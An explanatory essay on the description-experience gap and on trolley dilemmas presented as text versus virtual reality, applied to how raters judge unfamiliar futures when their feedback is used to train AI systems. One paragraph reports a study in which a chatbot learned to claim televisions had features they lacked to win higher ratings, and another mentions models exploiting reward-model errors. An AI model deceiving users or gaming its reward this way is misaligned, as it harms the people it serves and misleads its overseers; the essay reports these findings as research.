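# The description-experience gap and judging futures by text or by immersive simulation

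## Training AI on judgments of futures that nobody has lived through

The description-experience gap is a finding from the psychology of decision-making that people given the same options tend to choose differently depending on how they learn about them. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, they see outcomes one at a time and are never told the probabilities. People deciding from description act as if rare outcomes (in this literature, usually those with a probability of 20 percent or less) were more likely than they are, while people deciding from experience act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

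Researchers who work with immersive simulation study how people act and feel inside a computer-generated or staged scene that surrounds them with sights and sounds. Their work and research on the description-experience gap both matter to people who build AI systems, because these developers train their systems partly on human judgments and want some of those judgments to be about futures that nobody has lived through. Raters, the people whose judgments are used in training, can know such a future only by reading about it or seeing a simulation of it, and which of the two they do may change their judgment.

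### From a judgment to a trained system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in a paper of the same name. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and tune it on good answers that people wrote. Next they show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. This is easier for raters than writing an ideal answer, and it works for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, which have no single correct answer. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers and tends to give higher scores to those raters preferred. Finally they adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead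 of improving.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the raters' answers matter just as much.

Liu and colleagues call human feedback noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. Developers can average out much of the random noise by collecting more comparisons. A bias that comes from how they presented the options is worse, because it pushes most raters in the same direction and hiring more of them does not remove it.

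### Why anyone needs judgments about unfamiliar situations

Many comparisons between model answers are simple to judge. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer. The rater can decide this by reading the two answers or doing a quick search.

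In a hypothetical case, a town is considering handing its emergency services to an AI system that would answer calls, rank them, and send out ambulances and fire crews. An AI adviser recommends the change, and the adviser's developers want to train it on whether raters think the recommendation is good, but no rater has lived in such a town.

The developers can't avoid the problem by asking only about familiar situations, because people with different values can make the same choices there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Somebody who cares only about the number of people harmed and somebody who thinks it wrong to cause harm to anyone will disagree about this case, but they agree in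 common cases, such as when one of the tracks is empty. A reward model trained only on common cases therefore cannot distinguish the two views. Similarly, when the town has an ambulance free for every caller, a system that tries to save the most lives and a system that serves callers in the order they rang will send out the same ambulances. The two systems would act differently on the night of a flood, so the developers have to ask about the flood.

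Reddy and colleagues built a program that generates hypothetical behaviours, has the user label them as good, unsafe or neutral, and fits a reward model to the labels. It searches for behaviours on which its current estimates disagree, behaviours it scores very high or very low, and behaviours unlike those already covered. In a simple navigation task, the resulting model correctly identified every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one, while agents trained by older methods failed 75 percent of the time.

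These results come from simulated users, though, which, unlike human raters, don't have to picture the flood to label it. Reddy and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty and added a term that keeps the invented cases realistic, because without it the program can produce cases that the user can't make sense of.

### One town, presented three ways

A developer could describe the town in text. The rater reads that ambulances will arrive two minutes sooner on average, and that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the system will fail during a major emergency, with deaths that human dispatchers would have prevented. (The town and the figures are invented.) Text has the advantage that it can describe things that have not happened yet and even things that "nobody will ever experience", as Hertwig and Wulff (2021) point out in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of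 Risk*.

Or the developer could generate rollouts, each simulating one year in the life of the town, and have the rater watch them one after another. In most of them the ambulances come a little faster and nothing else happens, but occasionally there is a disaster. The rater isn't told that the chance of disaster is 5 percent in each rollout, and a rater who watches ten has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none.

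The rater could instead put on a headset and find herself in a kitchen where a neighbour has collapsed. The rater calls the emergency number, a synthetic voice answers and asks sensible questions, and she waits for an ambulance. The designer can have it arrive, or can set the scene on the night of the flood, when no ambulance comes.

### Two things people mean by "experience"

The rollouts and the kitchen have very little in common, although people might naturally say that both let the rater "experience" the town.

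Watching rollouts is a way of learning frequencies, like the laboratory tasks behind the description-experience gap, which involve no immersion. Hertwig and Wulff describe the standard set-up as a "computerized money machine" with two buttons on a screen, each standing for an unknown set of payoffs. The participant clicks, sees an amount, clicks again, and in the most common version makes one real choice at the end. The gap appears between people who did this and people who read the payoffs and their odds.

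The kitchen shows the rater what a failure might be like but not how often to expect one. Studies of this kind are common in moral psychology. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers, many of them about versions of the trolley problem. What people judge right in a text often differs from what they do in the headset, although several studies found little difference. The description-experience gap can hardly explain that difference. In the classic trolley problem, the reader learns that five people will die unless someone acts and that one will die if someone does, so there is no rare outcome to overweight or underweight.

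So a developer cannot conclude from the button-clicking experiments that raters in a headset will neglect rare disasters. The opposite seems at least as likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite experiments in which people who imagined an event, such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested, afterwards thought it more probable. If a simulated walk through the flood works the same way, it will leave the rater too afraid of a failure, whereas ten uneventful rollouts would have left her not afraid enough. This is a guess, and Hertwig and Wulff leave a related question open. They distinguish the statistical properties of a risk from its "qualia", or how it feels to the person facing it, and ask whether the earthquake simulators in Japanese disaster training centres convey something that even the best descriptions leave out.

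A developer could combine immersion with learning from experience by having a rater walk through fifty simulated years in the town, with events occurring at their true rates and most years dull. Compared with reading the paragraph, she would be immersed in the future and would also learn the odds from experience. If her verdict changed, nobody would know which of these differences caused it.

### Immersion, interactivity and presence

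Researchers don't all use the terms "immersion" and "presence" in the same way. In *A Separate Reality*, Slater and colleagues (2022) use "immersion" only for the objective capabilities of the equipment, such as the width of the field of view and whether the picture changes correctly when the wearer turns her head. Presence is the wearer's subjective response. They compare immersion to the wavelength of light, which is physical, and presence to colour, which the observer's visual system produces and which can differ between people. Pucci and Gagliardi, however, quote a definition in which immersion is itself a psychological reaction. The equipment-based usage is more practical for collecting judgments, because a developer can specify a headset but can't guarantee that the wearer will feel present.

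*Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (Slater, 2009) separates presence into two parts. Place illusion is the sense of being in the place the scene depicts, and plausibility is the sense that the events there are really happening. The headset wearer knows throughout that neither is true. Slater and colleagues give the example of a virtual metal cube that hangs in the air and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back to protect their toes.

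Interactivity is separate from immersion. *Defining Virtual Reality* (Steuer, 1992) defines it as the extent to which users can change the form and content of a mediated environment in real time. A text game on an old monitor can be highly interactive with no immersion. The kitchen scene could be highly immersive but barely interactive, if the rater can only look around while it plays out, or it could let her hang up, carry the neighbour to her car and drive to the hospital herself. In the interactive version she learns about her own options as well as the AI system, and two raters may see quite different events.

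One of Slater's own examples suggests that more presence does not always give better judgments. His group reconstructed a 1983 Dire Straits concert in virtual reality, with a computer-generated audience, and ran a pilot study with 20 people. About half of them perceived unpleasant things going on in the crowd, and some women felt that men in the audience were staring at them and feared harassment. The participants were sincerely judging events that the designers had not programmed, including the staring. Similarly, a rater in the kitchen could turn against the AI dispatcher because a paramedic seemed callous, when the animation had accidentally made him look that way.

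Plausibility depends partly on whether the scene meets the wearer's expectations, and in a study with virtual patients many doctors complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on their virtual desk. A working paramedic would probably notice many such faults in the town that an accountant would miss, so the scene may be least convincing to the rater whose judgment is most useful. A developer also can't just ask raters how present they felt, because presence questionnaires may create some of what they measure. Slater once asked people about the "colourfulness" of their previous day, a concept he had made up, and their answers still correlated with other things.

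### What "better" could mean

Suppose raters who read the paragraph reject the AI dispatcher and raters who visit the kitchen accept it. Which group the developer should train on depends on what makes a judgment good, and there are at least four possible standards for that.

One standard is agreement with real behaviour or with lived judgment, meaning the value people put on a situation while they are in it. The developer would want the answers that best match what residents say after some years with the system, or what they do, such as whether they still call the number or drive to the hospital themselves. No such residents exist for an unprecedented future, so the developer has to test the format on something people have already lived with and hope the result carries over.

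Stability is easier to check, by asking the same rater again a week later or by rewording the paragraph so that the system gets through 95 years in 100 instead of failing in 5. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) gave participants the same six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49 percent changed their rating, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used a format closer to AI training, in which participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Over two weeks and up to ten sessions, the researchers repeated the same six pairs of patients among many others, shuffling the layout so that participants would not recognise them. On the easy pairs in the larger study, participants made the same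 choice about 99 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, across both studies, they changed their answers around 10 to 18 percent of the time. If a format produced judgments of the town that were no more stable than this, a fair share of the training data would be down to chance, and in the controversial cases that are worth asking about.

A developer might also ask whether raters weight probabilities correctly, so that a 5 percent chance of failure counts as 5 percent in their choices. Hertwig and Wulff measure over- and underweighting against the objective odds, not against what a person happened to see. By that measure, a rater who sees no failures in ten rollouts and ignores the risk is underweighting it, even if she reasoned correctly from what she saw. But sampling can also improve accuracy. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of investment decisions in which students who sampled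 possible returns from historical data estimated the chance of a loss more accurately than students who read a numerical description. The sampling tool also graphed the returns as they came in, so the graph may explain some of the improvement.

The last standard is endorsement, in which the developer shows the rater both formats and asks which of her two answers she stands by. Unlike the probability standard, this respects her authority over her own values. But she can't forget the kitchen once she has seen it, and she may read "5 percent" differently than she would have before.

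These standards can conflict. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff attribute their calm in the face of volcanologists' warnings to decades without an eruption. The residents judge from experience that the place is fine, but that experience is a poor guide to the odds. The AI-run town would have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and residents who were content at the end of those ten years would be in much the same position. A developer who treats lived judgment as the truth would then mark the readers of the paragraph as wrong for worrying about a disaster that might kill people.

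People can also endorse a judgment when they make it and later endorse the opposite one. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues added a window after every choice where participants could confirm it or go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials on the repeated pairs, including the controversial ones, yet some confirmed opposite answers to the same pair on different days. Stable judgments can still ignore relevant information, as when a rater rejects anything automated, whatever the odds.

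Approval can also differ from results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers, played by a language model. The customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, before they found out what they had bought. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell, because the chatbot had learned to claim, among other things, that televisions had features they lacked.

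## Stated odds and sampled outcomes lead people to different choices

Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can look up the side effects. Up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever, and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor can read the same figures, but she has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. After 1,000 vaccinations, the chance that she has seen none is about 93 percent. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suggest that this difference in experience is one reason doctors and patients disagree.

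A rater who reads that the AI dispatcher has a 5 percent chance of a disastrous failure each year is in the parents' position, and a rater who watches rollouts is in the doctor's. A developer needs to know how much their choices will differ and why. If they differ only because the people watching rollouts have seen too few, the developer can show more. If people treat odds they have observed differently from odds they have read, more rollouts won't close the gap.

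### The 2004 experiment

Theories of risky choice used to rest almost entirely on experiments in which people read the odds. Hertwig and colleagues mention a literature search that found 226 situations in which people chose between a sure thing and a gamble with two outcomes. In all 226, participants received a description.

Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons that gave points, and the participants seemed to neglect rare outcomes. Unlike the readers in earlier studies, they learned the odds from experience and chose many times instead of once. To find out which difference mattered, Hertwig and colleagues let people learn from experience but had them make only one choice that counted.

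The researchers recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read the amounts and probabilities for each problem on a computer screen. The other half saw two buttons and learned only that each one stood for some set of payoffs. When a student clicked a button, the computer drew an amount at random, using the true probabilities, and showed it. These draws were free and earned no money. Students could click in any order and as often as they liked, and the researchers encouraged them to continue until they felt confident. The students then chose the button they wanted to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student saw three of the six problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each format.

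One problem offered a choice between an 80 percent chance of winning 4 points and 3 points for sure. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who sampled outcomes. The samplers chose as if the rare outcome, a 20 percent chance of getting nothing, hardly mattered.

Another problem more closely resembles the town with the AI dispatcher. People chose between a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points and a certain loss of 3, which is slightly better on average. Sixty-four percent of the readers accepted the certain loss, much as people pay for insurance, but only 28 percent of the samplers did.

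Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Hertwig and colleagues had predicted that samplers would give rare outcomes too little weight. All six differences went in the predicted direction, and five were statistically significant. With 25 people per group, the size of each difference is only a rough estimate. The samplers' choices closely resembled those in Barron and Erev's study, so Hertwig and colleagues concluded that learning from experience, rather than choosing repeatedly, produced the neglect of rare outcomes.

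### Sampling, partial feedback and full feedback

Researchers call the 2004 procedure the sampling design, because people first explore the options for free and then make one choice. Barron and Erev used what is now called the partial-feedback design, in which every click is a real choice with a real payoff. Participants must therefore choose between trying the less familiar button to learn more about it and staying with the one that has paid best so far. In the full-feedback design, people also see what the other button would have paid, so they learn about both buttons whichever they press.

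Watching rollouts is closest to the sampling design, since the rater loses nothing in a simulated disaster and gives her verdict at the end. Unlike in that design, though, the developer usually decides how many rollouts she watches. A resident of the town would be in something like the partial-feedback design. She learns about the AI dispatcher while living with the consequences of its decisions, and she never finds out what human dispatchers would have done on the same night.

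### How large the gap is

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, the largest collection of evidence on the sampling design. Their first measure of the gap compares the percentages of people choosing each option under description and experience, as in the 2004 experiment. Their second compares how often choices in each condition match the predictions of prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between described gambles, in which people overweight small probabilities. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the first measure and 13.4 on the second.

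The average gap is much larger when people choose between a risky option and a safe one than when both options are risky. Hertwig and Wulff's later review reports gaps of 18.7 and 7 points from the meta-analysis, while Wulff and colleagues give 20.2 and 7.5 in the meta-analysis itself. The smaller number is less certain, because the gap between two risky options is 7.5 points on the measure based on prospect theory but only 2.1 on the simple comparison of choices. So the gap is close to 20 points with a safe option, however researchers measure it, but may be close to zero without one. The few studies with partial feedback show a similar pattern, with gaps of 22.7 points when one option is safe and 7.9 when both are risky.

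The gap also grows as the rare outcome gets rarer, at least when one option is safe. Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points for probabilities of 5 percent and lower. This average seems to pool both types of problem, which would explain why it is below 18.7.

There are two likely reasons why the gap shrinks when both options are risky. Both options may contain a rare outcome, and neglecting both outcomes may lead to the same choice as neglecting neither. A gap is also harder to detect in such problems. In 40 percent of the choices between two risky options that Wulff and colleagues analysed, overweighting and underweighting rare outcomes predicted the same choice, so no gap could have appeared. This was true of only 13 percent of choices with one safe option.

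So for the town, the size of the gap depends on what the developer compares the AI dispatcher with. Human dispatchers also sometimes make fatal mistakes, so a fair comparison is between two risky options, and the smaller gap applies. If the developer shows rollouts only of the AI system and lets raters think of the present arrangement as safe, they face a choice between a risky option and a seemingly safe one, the kind of choice that has produced the larger gap.

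### Too few draws to see the rare outcome

The most important cause of the gap is that people sample too little. The chance of never seeing an outcome of probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For an outcome with a 1 percent chance and 20 draws, this is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent.

For a 95 percent chance of seeing the outcome at least once, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which takes roughly 3/p draws when p is small.

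| Probability of the outcome | Chance of never seeing it in 20 draws | Draws needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 36 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 82 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 98 percent | about 3,000 |

The students in the 2004 experiment drew a median of 15 times, or about seven times from each button. In a problem where one button had a 10 percent chance of paying 32 points, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. What students saw affected what they chose. In the problem with the possible loss of 32 points, 12 students saw the loss less often than its probability predicted, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted, 6 took it.

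Sampling can mislead people even when they see the outcome. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a button with a 10 percent chance of some event. On average they see it twice, matching the true chance. But only 285 see it exactly twice, while 392 see it once or never and 323 see it more than twice. More people will therefore underestimate the chance than overestimate it, even though the draws are fair.

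The same happens with ten rollouts of the town. Most raters see no disaster, 32 percent see one, and 9 percent see two or more. No rater can see the true rate of 5 percent, because the observed rate in ten rollouts is either zero or at least 10 percent.

People mostly stop drawing early. In the 55 datasets where participants could stop when they liked, Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws, and in 36 percent of cases the person missed at least one possible outcome. One explanation they discuss is that small samples make choices look easy, which gives people little reason to continue. With only a few draws, the observed averages of the two options tend to differ more than the true averages. The median difference between the options was about 40 percent in the outcomes samplers saw and 19 percent in the descriptions readers were given.

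Paying people more helps a bit. In one study that Wulff and colleagues cite, participants drew 11 times at ordinary stakes and 33 times when the stakes were ten times higher. But 33 draws still leave a 72 percent chance of missing a 1 percent outcome. For a failure that happens once in a thousand years, a developer would need to show each rater about 3,000 simulated years to be likely to include one, which is practical only if the rater can also see the stated odds or a summary of the rollouts.

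### Draws that came last

Hertwig and colleagues also found signs of recency, with later draws influencing choices more than earlier ones. They split each student's draws from each button into two halves and checked which button looked better in each half. The first half predicted 59 percent of final choices, and the second half predicted 75 percent. If people rely mainly on their last few draws, they will underweight rare outcomes even after many draws, because the last few are unlikely to include one.

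Evidence for this effect from later studies is mixed. Wulff and colleagues counted 21 analyses, of which ten found recency, nine found no effect of order, and two found that earlier draws mattered more. They pooled the raw data and found recency when participants decided for themselves when to stop drawing, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

This suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. People may instead stop when the draws have just made one button look clearly better. Their last draws would then agree with their choice because those draws made them stop. Wulff and colleagues simulated people who follow rules of this sort and found that recency appeared, but they regard the question as unsettled and note that such a stopping rule can't by itself lead people to underweight rare outcomes.

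Recency should therefore be less of a problem if a developer decides in advance how many rollouts each rater sees. This may not hold for rollouts, because watching a simulated year in a town takes much longer than reading a number on a button, and a rater may have forgotten the third year by the time she reaches the fortieth.

### Odds that the sampler can only estimate

Someone who reads "10 percent" knows the probability, while someone who has seen an outcome once in ten draws has only an estimate, and the true figure could easily be 3 percent or 25 percent. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity", and many people dislike it. In experiments that began with Daniel Ellsberg's in 1961, people preferred to bet on an urn when they knew the mix of colours in it.

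A dislike of ambiguity would not by itself explain the 2004 results. If it made samplers avoid the gamble, they would have gambled less than readers in both problems described above, but they gambled more. It may still affect the size of the gap. One study found that people gave the chance of a good outcome less weight after sampling, even when their samples matched the true odds. Other studies, with designs closer to the original, found that people overweighted rare outcomes even more after sampling than after reading. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, connect this to a common finding in research on ambiguity, that people who don't know the odds distinguish less sharply between degrees of likelihood.

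Samplers may not know all the possible outcomes. A student who draws seven zeros from a button has no reason to suspect that it sometimes pays 32. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) report in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that studies that told samplers which outcomes were possible found little underweighting, and some found overweighting. Samplers also sometimes suspect outcomes that can't happen. A student who has drawn both 4 and 0 from one button may suspect that the button that has always paid 3 will also pay nothing some day. If she then takes the gamble, a researcher will record that she neglected its rare zero, when she was actually worried that the other button would pay zero.

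This part of the problem is easy to fix. Before the first rollout, a developer can tell raters that the system might fail during a major emergency, without giving the odds. The raters will then at least know that such a failure is possible, even though they have not yet seen one.

### How much weight a probability gets

The causes so far concern what samplers know. The remaining one concerns what people do with a probability once they have it.

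In prospect theory, people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which researchers infer from choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) sets the shape of the curve. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, so the curve looks like a backwards S. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

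For a 1 percent chance of a loss, p^γ is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042, and (1 − p)^γ is about 0.993. These add up to 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04. So people who read about a 1 percent chance of a loss choose as if it were about 4 percent.

The formula gives a 10 percent chance of a loss a weight of 17 percent. In the problem with the possible loss of 32 points, 17 percent of 32 is 5.4, much worse than the certain loss of 3, so the formula predicts that people will accept the certain loss, as most readers did. Under prospect theory, people also feel a large loss somewhat less than in proportion to its size, but the certain loss still comes out ahead. By the same formula, a rater who reads about the town would overweight the 5 percent chance of failure, treating it as about 11 percent, while a rater who has watched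 ten uneventful rollouts and takes them at face value would wrongly treat it as zero. These estimates come from choices about modest sums of money, though, and may not carry over unchanged to people dying in a flood.

Samplers don't necessarily use a different curve. Researchers judge underweighting against the true odds, so someone can overweight a rare outcome relative to how often she saw it and still count as underweighting it, because it came up too rarely in her sample. Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies students had seen, and found that an ordinary curve that overweights small probabilities explained the samplers' choices well enough.

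Aydogan and Gao point out that averaging across people can also create a false gap. Suppose that a loss has a 10 percent chance and everyone draws five times, with half the people never seeing it and the other half seeing it once. The two halves observe rates of zero and 20 percent. If everyone uses the 1992 formula, their weights are zero and about 26 percent, which average 13 percent, while people who are told "10 percent" give the loss a weight of 17 percent. The samplers as a group seem to care less about the risk, although they used the same formula as the readers.

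Attempts to measure the samplers' curve directly have given mixed results. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 14 found that people overweighted rare outcomes after sampling and 12 found that they underweighted them. Three found weaker overweighting than after reading the odds, one found weights nearly equal to the probabilities, and two were inconclusive. The studies used different procedures and estimation methods, and some reached opposite conclusions from the same data. When Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to their own collection, samplers choosing between a risky and a safe option weighted the observed frequencies roughly correctly, while those choosing between two risky options overweighted small frequencies. They warn against relying much on these estimates.

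### What remains when the samples are fair

Small samples do not seem to explain the whole gap, because it persists on average even when people see rare outcomes about as often as the true odds imply. Researchers have arranged this in several ways, such as requiring 100 draws or controlling the draws to match the true odds. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap in these studies averaged 14.8 percentage points, but it ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

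Some of the methods cause problems of their own. One method gives readers, as their stated odds, the frequencies that a particular sampler saw. If that sampler never saw the 32 points, the reader chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and both people take the 3. The gap vanishes in that case, but only because the choice has become trivial.

Wulff and colleagues instead looked for cases in their data where a sampler happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true value. They found 3,681, and the gap was still there. In five of the six problems with enough such cases to examine separately, samplers gave the rare outcome less weight than readers did. This is good evidence that the gap has some cause besides unrepresentative samples, although the people with accurate samples were not randomly selected. Most had decided for themselves when to stop sampling, and people who stop at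 different points may also differ in how they choose.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the causes of the gap in a single experiment. Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colours, and all participants knew how much money each colour was worth. One group read the percentage of each colour. Another turned over every card exactly once, knowing they had seen the whole deck, so they had the same information in a different form. Three other versions of this card-turning task, labelled "no records", "ambiguous" and "restricted", let the researchers test for the effects of memory, ambiguity and unrepresentative samples by comparing groups that differed in only one respect.

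When they compared the choices directly, only unrepresentative samples produced a statistically significant gap by themselves. When they fitted weighting curves to the choices, they found some evidence of a smaller gap that didn't depend on the samples and seemed to come from a mixture of ambiguity and how people process what they have seen. The curves also showed that people overweighted rare outcomes whenever the samples were representative, whether they had read about the outcomes or sampled them.

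Aydogan and Gao also had participants draw every outcome without replacement, so that everyone saw exactly the true frequencies. They first measured how much each person valued different amounts of money, to separate attitudes to money from attitudes to probabilities. According to Cubitt and colleagues, the result supports the view that people overweight rare outcomes after sampling, but less than after reading the odds.

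These results are consistent with a large gap caused by small samples and a smaller one that remains when samples are representative. If this is right, raters who see a representative set of rollouts won't neglect the rare disaster. They will probably give it somewhat too much weight, as people who read the odds do, but their weighting will be closer to the true odds. The popular claim that experience makes people ignore rare events would then be true mainly of people who have seen too few outcomes.

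Klingebiel and Zhu object that even a fair sample leaves the true odds uncertain. In their example, a manager can keep an old product that returns $2 million for sure or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing. She has seen five launches by other firms, and one succeeded. The new product is the better bet if its true chance of success is above 16.7 percent, since 16.7 percent of $12 million is about $2 million. If someone told her the chance was exactly 20 percent, she could be certain that the new product was better on average, but with only five launches to go on, the true chance might well be below 16.7 percent.

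Klingebiel and Zhu calculate how likely that is by first assuming that every chance of success between 0 and 100 percent is equally plausible, then updating on the five launches. They get 26 percent, and ten times as many launches with the same success rate would only lower it to 22 percent. So a manager who has seen one success in five has less reason to be confident than one who knows the odds, even though the percentages look identical. If she keeps the old product, she is not necessarily neglecting a rare success.

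To test whether this matters, they added a third group to the usual two. These participants had the same evidence as the people who made the draws, but they only read a record of it, for instance that a button had paid nothing four times and $12 once. They gave small probabilities less weight than people who read stated odds, so part of the gap comes from the weaker evidence in a sample. People who made the draws themselves gave small probabilities even less weight, so part of the gap comes from experience. Both groups with samples paid attention to how strong their evidence was, and they chose the option with the higher average payoff more often than people who read stated odds.

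The same method can be applied to the town. A rater who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees ten rollouts without a disaster should still think it about 57 percent likely that the rate is above 5 percent, so ten quiet years are weak evidence of safety. Much of that 57 percent, however, comes from the starting assumption that a system that fails every other year is as plausible as one that fails once a century. A rater who thinks no town would consider such a bad system should arrive at a lower figure.

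### A gap at even odds

All of these explanations concern rare outcomes or uncertainty about the odds. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap when no outcome was rare. Participants chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always won 20 points, and another won either 40 or nothing, with equal chances. Two more doors worked the same way, but with losses. The same participants also chose between written versions of these options, with a pie chart showing the gamble's odds.

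When people read the options, they avoided the gamble when they stood to win and took it when they stood to lose, as people usually do in such experiments. When they had learned the options by opening doors, they gambled more for gains than for losses. The outcomes they had seen were close to the true 50/50 split, so unrepresentative samples can't be the reason. In a second experiment, people first learned about the doors and then made all their choices without seeing results, in case the excitement of winning and losing had affected them. The gap appeared again, although the usual preference for gambling with losses in the written choices was not statistically significant this time.

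Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people may value amounts differently when they learn about them from experience. Memory is another possible explanation. Klingebiel and Zhu cite work by Madan and colleagues (2014) indicating that extreme outcomes may be overrepresented in memory relative to how often they occurred. In the door experiment, winning 40 was the best possible outcome and losing 40 was the worst. If those two outcomes came to mind most readily, the risky door would look better than it was for gains and worse than it was for losses, which fits what people chose.

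The flood is the worst thing that can happen in a rollout of the town. If extreme outcomes affect raters in the same way there, a rater who sees the flood could conclude that such disasters are common, while a rater who doesn't see it has no flood to remember and may ignore the risk. The two could disagree about the AI dispatcher only because they saw different rollouts.

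## Moral dilemmas read as text and acted out in virtual reality

The trolley problem involves no sampling or odds, since the choice is always between five deaths and one. If people choose differently in a headset than on paper, the presentation is the likely cause. Psychologists have compared the two for more than a decade, and their experiments are probably the largest body of direct evidence on how text and immersion affect judgment differently.

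Most of them use either the switch version, in which a person can pull a lever to divert the trolley towards one worker, or the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. When people answer in writing, most accept pulling the lever and most reject pushing the man. Researchers call killing one to save five the "utilitarian" choice because it saves the most lives, and they use the label whatever the person's reason for choosing it.

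### Large gaps, mostly on the footbridge

Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people the same trolley dilemmas in writing and as a simulation. On average, participants made the utilitarian choice in 95 percent of the simulated dilemmas and 76 percent of the written ones, as Pucci and Gagliardi report in their review. People who read the dilemmas first changed their answers more when they reached the simulation, and some of them had called the sacrifice wrong in writing. People who started with the simulation tended to stick to their choices afterwards. So a developer who shows raters both formats and asks which answer they stand by would have to vary the order.

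This simulation was not very immersive, since it ran on a desktop screen and participants looked down on the tracks from above, as Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) note in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. The 19-point gap is therefore better evidence of the effect of animation than of the effect of headsets.

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) used a headset for the footbridge dilemma in *Virtual Morality*. The participant stood on the bridge behind a large man and had 30 seconds to look around before a voice announced that a train was coming. After another 25 seconds, the voice said that she could save the people on the track by pushing the man, and that it was her choice. She had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and then saw what happened. A separate group read the dilemma along with nine other dilemmas. They had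 ten seconds to answer whether pushing him was morally acceptable, and another ten to answer whether they would do it.

In the first experiment, with 40 people from a university participant pool, 70 percent of the headset group pushed the man, while 20 percent of the readers called pushing him acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public. This time 19 of the 30 people in the headset group (63.3 percent) pushed him, while 3 of the 30 readers (10 percent) called it acceptable and 3 said they would do it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 33 to 74 percentage points, which supports a real difference but leaves its size uncertain.

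In the second experiment, the headset group also scored much higher than the other group on a questionnaire that measures psychopathic traits, which random assignment should have prevented. The difference in scores probably explains little of the result, because the scores did not predict who pushed and the first experiment produced a similar gap without one.

Other researchers have found gaps of very different sizes. Pucci and Gagliardi give figures for Niforatos and colleagues (2020), Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023), and Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021, *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*). The table shows the percentage of utilitarian choices in each format.

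| Study | Dilemma | Simulation | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Trolley | 95 | 76 |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Trolley | 82 | 77 |
| Francis and colleagues, participant pool | Footbridge | 70 | 20 |
| Francis and colleagues, general public | Footbridge | 63 | 10 |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues | Footbridge | 53 | 18 |
| Terbeck and colleagues | Footbridge | 43 | 31 |

All six differences go in the same direction, but for the footbridge dilemma they range from 12 to 53 points. Some of this variation comes from the readers, whose approval ranges from 10 to 31 percent even though the dilemma is supposed to be the same.

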